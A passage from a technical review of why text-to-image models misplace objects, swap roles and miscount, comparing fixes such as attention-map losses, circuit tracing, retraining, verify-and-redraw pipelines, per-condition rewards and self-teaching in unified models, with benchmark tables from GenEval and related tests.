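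This is good evidence against the encoder as the main bottleneck in these three models, with two reservations. The judge compared the new images with the model's usual ones, so two pictures of a cat chasing a mouse would tie even if the prompt asked for the reverse. The averages may also retain some information about grammar. The second word of a caption is usually its subject, so an averaged "mouse" may still indicate that the mouse is doing the chasing. Passive prompts such as "a cat chased by a mouse" would test this, because the second word is then the animal being chased.

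### A bus below a toothbrush

Even if the text encoder represents the prompt correctly, attention could still link words to the wrong parts of the image. Yiflach and colleagues use the prompt "a bus below a toothbrush". Early in denoising, the attention maps for the two objects are diffuse and overlap. In a successful image, they separate until "bus" peaks in the lower half and "toothbrush" in the upper half. If "bus" dominates everywhere, no toothbrush appears. If the maps separate the wrong way round, the bus ends up on top. If they never separate, the same region draws on both words and may blend the objects, producing a bus with bristles, for example.

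Attend-and-Excite, the 2023 method from Chefer and colleagues, deals with the missing object. *Grounded Compositional and Diverse Text-to-3D with Pretrained Multi-View Diffusion Model* (2024) writes its loss as

$$L=\max_{s\in S}\left[1-\max\left(G(A_t^s)\right)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of object words, $A_t^s$ is the attention map of word $s$ at step $t$, and $G$ smooths the map. The inner maximum finds the word's strongest region, and the outer one picks the word that is worst off. Suppose the peak is 0.8 for "bus" and 0.3 for "toothbrush". The losses are 0.2 and 0.7, so $L=0.7$. The method then changes the latent slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $z_t\leftarrow z_t-\alpha_t\nabla L$, with $\alpha_t$ as the step size, which strengthens "toothbrush" somewhere in the picture.

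The formula has no term for "below", so a toothbrush under the bus satisfies it equally well. The formula does discourage fusion somewhat, because each region's weights add up to one, so the weights for "bus" and "toothbrush" can't both be close to one in the same region.

### A loss learned from attention maps

Yiflach and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with a small classifier trained to predict the spatial relation between two objects from their maps. During the first half of denoising, the system adjusts the latent to lower the loss $-\log\hat{p}(r)$, where $\hat{p}(r)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the requested relation $r$.

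Their first classifier failed because it relied on traces of the relation word in the maps of the object words. To collect maps for training, they ran the image model backwards on existing pictures, each with a prompt. When a picture showed a dog to the left of a cat but the prompt put the dog above the cat, the classifier output "above". So information about the relation word gets through the encoder and reaches the attention layers, even in models that often don't place objects accordingly, though the traces don't necessarily show which animal is above the other. To stop the classifier from using them, the researchers ran each picture with a correct and a wrong relation word and labelled both sets of maps with the relation shown in the picture.

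The table gives the percentage of images that show the right arrangement for GenEval's position prompts. The hand-written loss, FOR-Spatial, is an earlier rule about attention maps.

| Model | Unchanged | Hand-written loss | Learned loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5 | 26 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7 | 27 | 54 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 26 | 35 | 52 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 20 | 49 | 61 |

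These gains slow FLUX.1-dev from 11 seconds per image to six minutes. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, concentrating the extra computation in the first tenth of the steps cut the time from 90 to 25 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 65% to 60% on a separate set of prompts. This fits the view that the early steps determine the layout.

The repair left the image models' weights unchanged, so the models could already draw many of the arrangements they had been getting wrong. But the repair doesn't show which component lost the relation. A parser extracts the subject, relation and object from the prompt, and the classifier supplies the knowledge of what "below" looks like, so the method would help whether the fault was in the encoder, the attention layers or the image network. The method also doesn't extend easily to "chasing", because the two animals can be in the same positions whichever one is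 chasing the other.

### Tracing a relation through a transformer

Newer models such as FLUX replace separate cross-attention with joint attention, where each word and image region can draw on all the others. *QK-Edit* (2026) switched off parts of FLUX and found that joint attention determines the layout, while skipping the layers that process each token separately has a negligible effect. Within joint attention, the links between image regions determine the arrangement, so a word's attention map is only part of the explanation in these models.

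Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, traced how a spatial relation in the prompt reaches the image. They trained small transformers from scratch on images of two coloured shapes, with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". Every version learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belongs to which shape, and spatial relations last.

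One version represented each word as a random vector plus a marker for its position. Two of its attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) were mainly responsible for getting the shapes and their positions right. The first responded to the relation word from the first step, before any picture existed. For "above", it marked the canvas with a smooth gradient, strongest at the top, which showed where the first-named shape should go. A few steps later, the second head linked that area to the shape's name, such as "square". Disabling the first head's link to the relation word cut the accuracy of spatial relations from 67% to 33%, and disabling the second head's link to the shape words cut the accuracy of shapes from 90% to 76%. Disabling other heads made little difference.

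The model did much worse when the researchers removed the position markers. Without them, attention gives the same result for the words in any order, so a prompt for a red shape above a blue one produces the same image as a prompt for a blue shape above a red one.

The model learned a different method when its text encoder was T5, which mixes information between words, and the image network read both the relation and the shape from a single token. This worked as well on ordinary prompts, but accuracy collapsed when the researchers added one filler word, which shows that a harmless change of wording can break a model that seems to understand the sentence.

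Wang, Fan and Pan suggest that the encoder may therefore be the bottleneck in real systems. That conflicts with the averaging experiment, in which Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which both use T5, did not need the mixed information. The difference may lie in the training text, because a model can rely on one token when it sees only a few sentence patterns but not when it is trained on varied web captions. For large models, the averaging experiment is better evidence because it tested them directly.

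### Better examples and stronger encoders

Training a model on better examples tests whether its original data caused the failures. COMPASS, which Yiflach and colleagues used for comparison, retrains a model on images whose captions describe positions correctly and adds a module that gives it information about word order. It raised accuracy on position prompts from 7% to 51% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 20% to 60% for FLUX.1-dev. These gains support the idea that models learn positions poorly from ordinary captions. But COMPASS changed both the data and the handling of word order, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. It also lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy from 85% to 71% for colours and from 44% to 20% for counting.

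The best available comparison for stronger encoders is between complete models. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on GenEval.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Text encoder | Position | Counting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Diffusion | 3.5 billion | CLIP | 10.5 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 0.6 billion | T5-XXL | 6.8 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
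| Flux-Dev | Diffusion | 12 billion | CLIP and T5-XXL | 18.5 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| Flux-Schnell | Diffusion | 12 billion | CLIP and T5-XXL | 26.3 | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| Infinity-2B | Autoregressive | 2 billion | T5-XL | 27.0 | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Infinity-8B | Autoregressive | 8 billion | T5-XL | 57.8 | 77.8 | 82.4 |

PixArt-α has a large language encoder and still places objects worse than SDXL, which uses CLIP. PixArt-α's image network is much smaller, so its encoder may help but not enough to make up for the difference in size. The two Infinity models provide clearer evidence because both use the same type of text encoder, yet the larger one gets positions right about twice as often. A stronger encoder didn't produce that improvement. The larger model came out later and may also have had better training data.

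### Checking the image and drawing it again

*EPIC* corrects an image model's output without changing the model. A language model first turns the prompt into a fixed list of conditions. Separate tools check each condition, for example by detecting and counting objects or comparing their positions. If a colour or a number is wrong, an editing model changes the picture. If a spatial relation is wrong, the system usually starts again from new noise, because a local edit rarely fixes a layout. It may use up to 32 images or edits per prompt.

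EPIC raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's whole-image score on GenEval 2 from 34.2 to 71.5. Generating 32 images and keeping the one that a general judge rated highest gave only 41.6, so much of the benefit depends on checking the conditions one by one. EPIC still reached 64.0 without the editing model, and it reached 59.7 without reworded versions of the prompt.

The result supports the view that randomness is a large part of the problem. A model that satisfies a prompt in 5% of its images has about an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts ($1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$). Checking the images can find one that satisfies the prompt, but the next attempt is as likely to fail as before. The drop without rewordings also suggests that some failures depend on the prompt's wording.

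The method is less convincing outside the benchmark. On 200 prompts from another collection, DrawBench, people had no significant preference for EPIC's images over those of any rival, including plain single images. EPIC's checks are weakest on actions. According to a separate audit by GPT-5.6 Sol, its tools recognised only 36.7% of the correctly drawn actions and roles, compared with 61.8% of correct conditions overall. EPIC may therefore discard a correct image of, for example, a mouse chasing a cat.

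*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to unlucky starting noise and errors that grow during denoising. Its system builds the starting noise from an image that CLIP considers a good match for the prompt. At intervals, a vision-language model checks the unfinished picture for mistakes. If it finds any, the system adds noise back while steering away from the unwanted content, then denoises toward what is missing. The paper reports better alignment than earlier methods on two benchmarks. The starting image probably helps little with prompts that reverse the usual roles, because CLIP barely distinguishes them from prompts with the roles in their usual order.

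### Rewarding each condition separately

Ordinary training has no separate term for whether an image meets each condition in the prompt. Yu and Lu's method, *CAST*, adds one through reinforcement learning. The model generates 16 images for a prompt, and a vision-language judge scores every condition in each image. *CAST* compares each score with the average across the 16 images and finds the part of the image the judge used as evidence. If an image gets the cows right but the clocks wrong, training reinforces the region with the cows and discourages the one with the clocks.

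| Training of FLUX.2-dev | GenEval 2, overall |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 |
| One combined reward per image | 84.5 |
| Separate rewards, no regions | 85.1 |
| Separate rewards, regions assigned to the wrong conditions | 85.0 |
| Full method | 86.0 |

The gain is modest, but it took only 2,048 training images. In the fourth row, shuffling the regions removed their benefit, so the improvement depends on linking each condition with the right part of the picture. Like the preference training for anatomy, this result supports the idea that ordinary training gives too little feedback about specific mistakes. The same type of judge provided both the rewards and the benchmark scores, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. On Qwen-Image-2512, the overall score rose by a similar amount, from 78.0 to 80.8, but the position score rose only from 59.6 to 60.5, which is within the variation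 between seeds.

Yu and Lu also measured when the image takes shape. At each denoising step, they predicted the finished image and used CLIP to compare it with the prompt. The match rose steeply and then levelled off after 11% of denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the main layout was visible. Because CLIP handles word order poorly, the measurement is better evidence of when the mouse and the cat appear than of when their roles are settled.

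### Models that find what they can't draw

Unified models both interpret and generate images, so researchers can compare the two abilities. In *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, Park and Han (2026) gave such models correct pictures for the GenEval 2 prompts. The models answered questions about these pictures nearly as well for prompts with ten conditions as for prompts with three, and their attention matched each phrase to its region. When the models generated images from the same prompts, their scores fell close to zero on the longest ones. Park and Han caution that the two scores aren't directly comparable, and recognising a finished scene is surely easier than composing one. Still, these results make it hard to blame the failures on an inability to tell the phrases apart.

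The repair uses the model's ability to interpret images to train its ability to generate them. For each training image, the interpreting part marks where each phrase, such as "a checkered car", belongs. The generating part then learns to put the matching content in that region and keep it distinct from the content of other phrases. During training it also receives a rough map of the layout, which the researchers gradually withdraw so that the finished model needs only the prompt.

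The table gives whole-image scores on GenEval 2 for three of the four models.

| Model | Unchanged | Ordinary training on the new images | With self-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-3o 4B | 11.8 | 13.0 | 16.1 |
| BLIP-3o 8B | 13.5 | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| BAGEL | 19.7 | 26.5 | 27.3 |

The middle column matters because the extra training used 70,000 new images with captions. Those images accounted for nearly 90% of BAGEL's gain, which supports the view that training data is a cause. More than two-thirds of BLIP-3o 4B's gain came from self-teaching, which supports the view that the model fails to match phrases to the right regions of the image. The original BLIP-3o 4B drew "a penguin and three pink cows" as penguin-like cows.

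In another check, BLIP-3o 4B scored 15.5 without a layout map, 16.1 with the correct map, and 14.7 with a map that put the phrases in the wrong places. The benefit therefore comes from matching phrases to places, not from merely adding a map. Verbs were the exception to the general improvement, and on BLIP-3o 8B their score fell below that of the unchanged model. The marked regions belong to nouns, so they show where the mouse and the cat should be but not which one is chasing the other.

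### Whether attention is unsuited to logic

Vatsa and colleagues argue that these repairs don't address the causes of the failures. They trace the failures to training captions that almost never contain negation, to metrics that give plausible pictures high scores, and to the architecture itself. They argue that attention spreads continuous weights over everything at once, while a prompt such as "exactly three apples" or "no flowers" requires a discrete decision, and that the model has no counter that stops at three. They conclude that larger versions of the same design can't fix these failures and that progress requires new forms of representation and reasoning.

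The counting results fit this view, since exact numbers remain among the hardest requests. But the claim that attention is fundamentally unsuited to logic is too strong. Wang, Fan and Pan trained small transformers that learned eight discrete spatial relations, and they identified the attention head that handled them. The language models that solved many of the GenOlympiad prompts, by rewriting them or drawing with code, also rely on attention. Toy shapes are far simpler than a full scene, but the result with them shows that attention can implement such a rule when training requires it.

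Vatsa and colleagues also cite interference between conditions as a sign of the architectural flaw, but the rates in their worked example are illustrative, not measured. Results from Yiflach and colleagues allow a rough check for spatial relations, although the prompts with one relation weren't matched to those with two. FLUX.1-dev got one relation right 20% of the time and two relations among three objects 5% of the time, close to the 4% expected if the relations were independent. With the learned loss, the figures were 61% and 36%, close to the expected 37%. Neither pair shows interference, but DALL-E 3's results on ConceptMix did show signs of it, so interference seems to depend on the model and the kind of condition.

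Evidence on scale is mixed. From Infinity-2B to Infinity-8B, the counting score rose from 59.7% to 77.8%, along with the large gain in positions. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the same step raised the score for left-right and above-below relations from 0.240 to 0.365, but the depth score only from 0.406 to 0.414. Shahabadi and colleagues conclude that some abilities need more than size. Consistent with this, Flux-Dev places objects less accurately than Infinity-2B despite having six times as many parameters.

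The scores for interactions such as "holding" and "wearing" can't show whether scaling helps with who does what, because they hardly separate the best model from the worst. All six models scored between 0.308 and 0.316, including SDXL and PixArt-α, which trail badly elsewhere. The small rise from 0.310 to 0.316 therefore doesn't support the pessimistic view.

Infinity-8B's lead has also raised the question of whether autoregressive models are better suited to complex scenes. Infinity-8B builds an image from coarse to fine, and each stage can use the structure that earlier stages set. Shahabadi and colleagues suggest that this may keep the objects consistent. However, the smaller Infinity-2B scores only slightly higher overall than Flux-Schnell, 68.0 to 67.4. The models also differ in size, data and encoder, and GenEval's detector misjudges some newer images, so the comparison does not isolate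 the effect of the method. It also cannot test the claim about attention, because Infinity is a transformer too.

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of the same size on the same captions, with the same text encoder, and have people judge the images each produces for matched prompts such as "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat". Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the performance gap between familiar and reversed scenes narrows as models grow.
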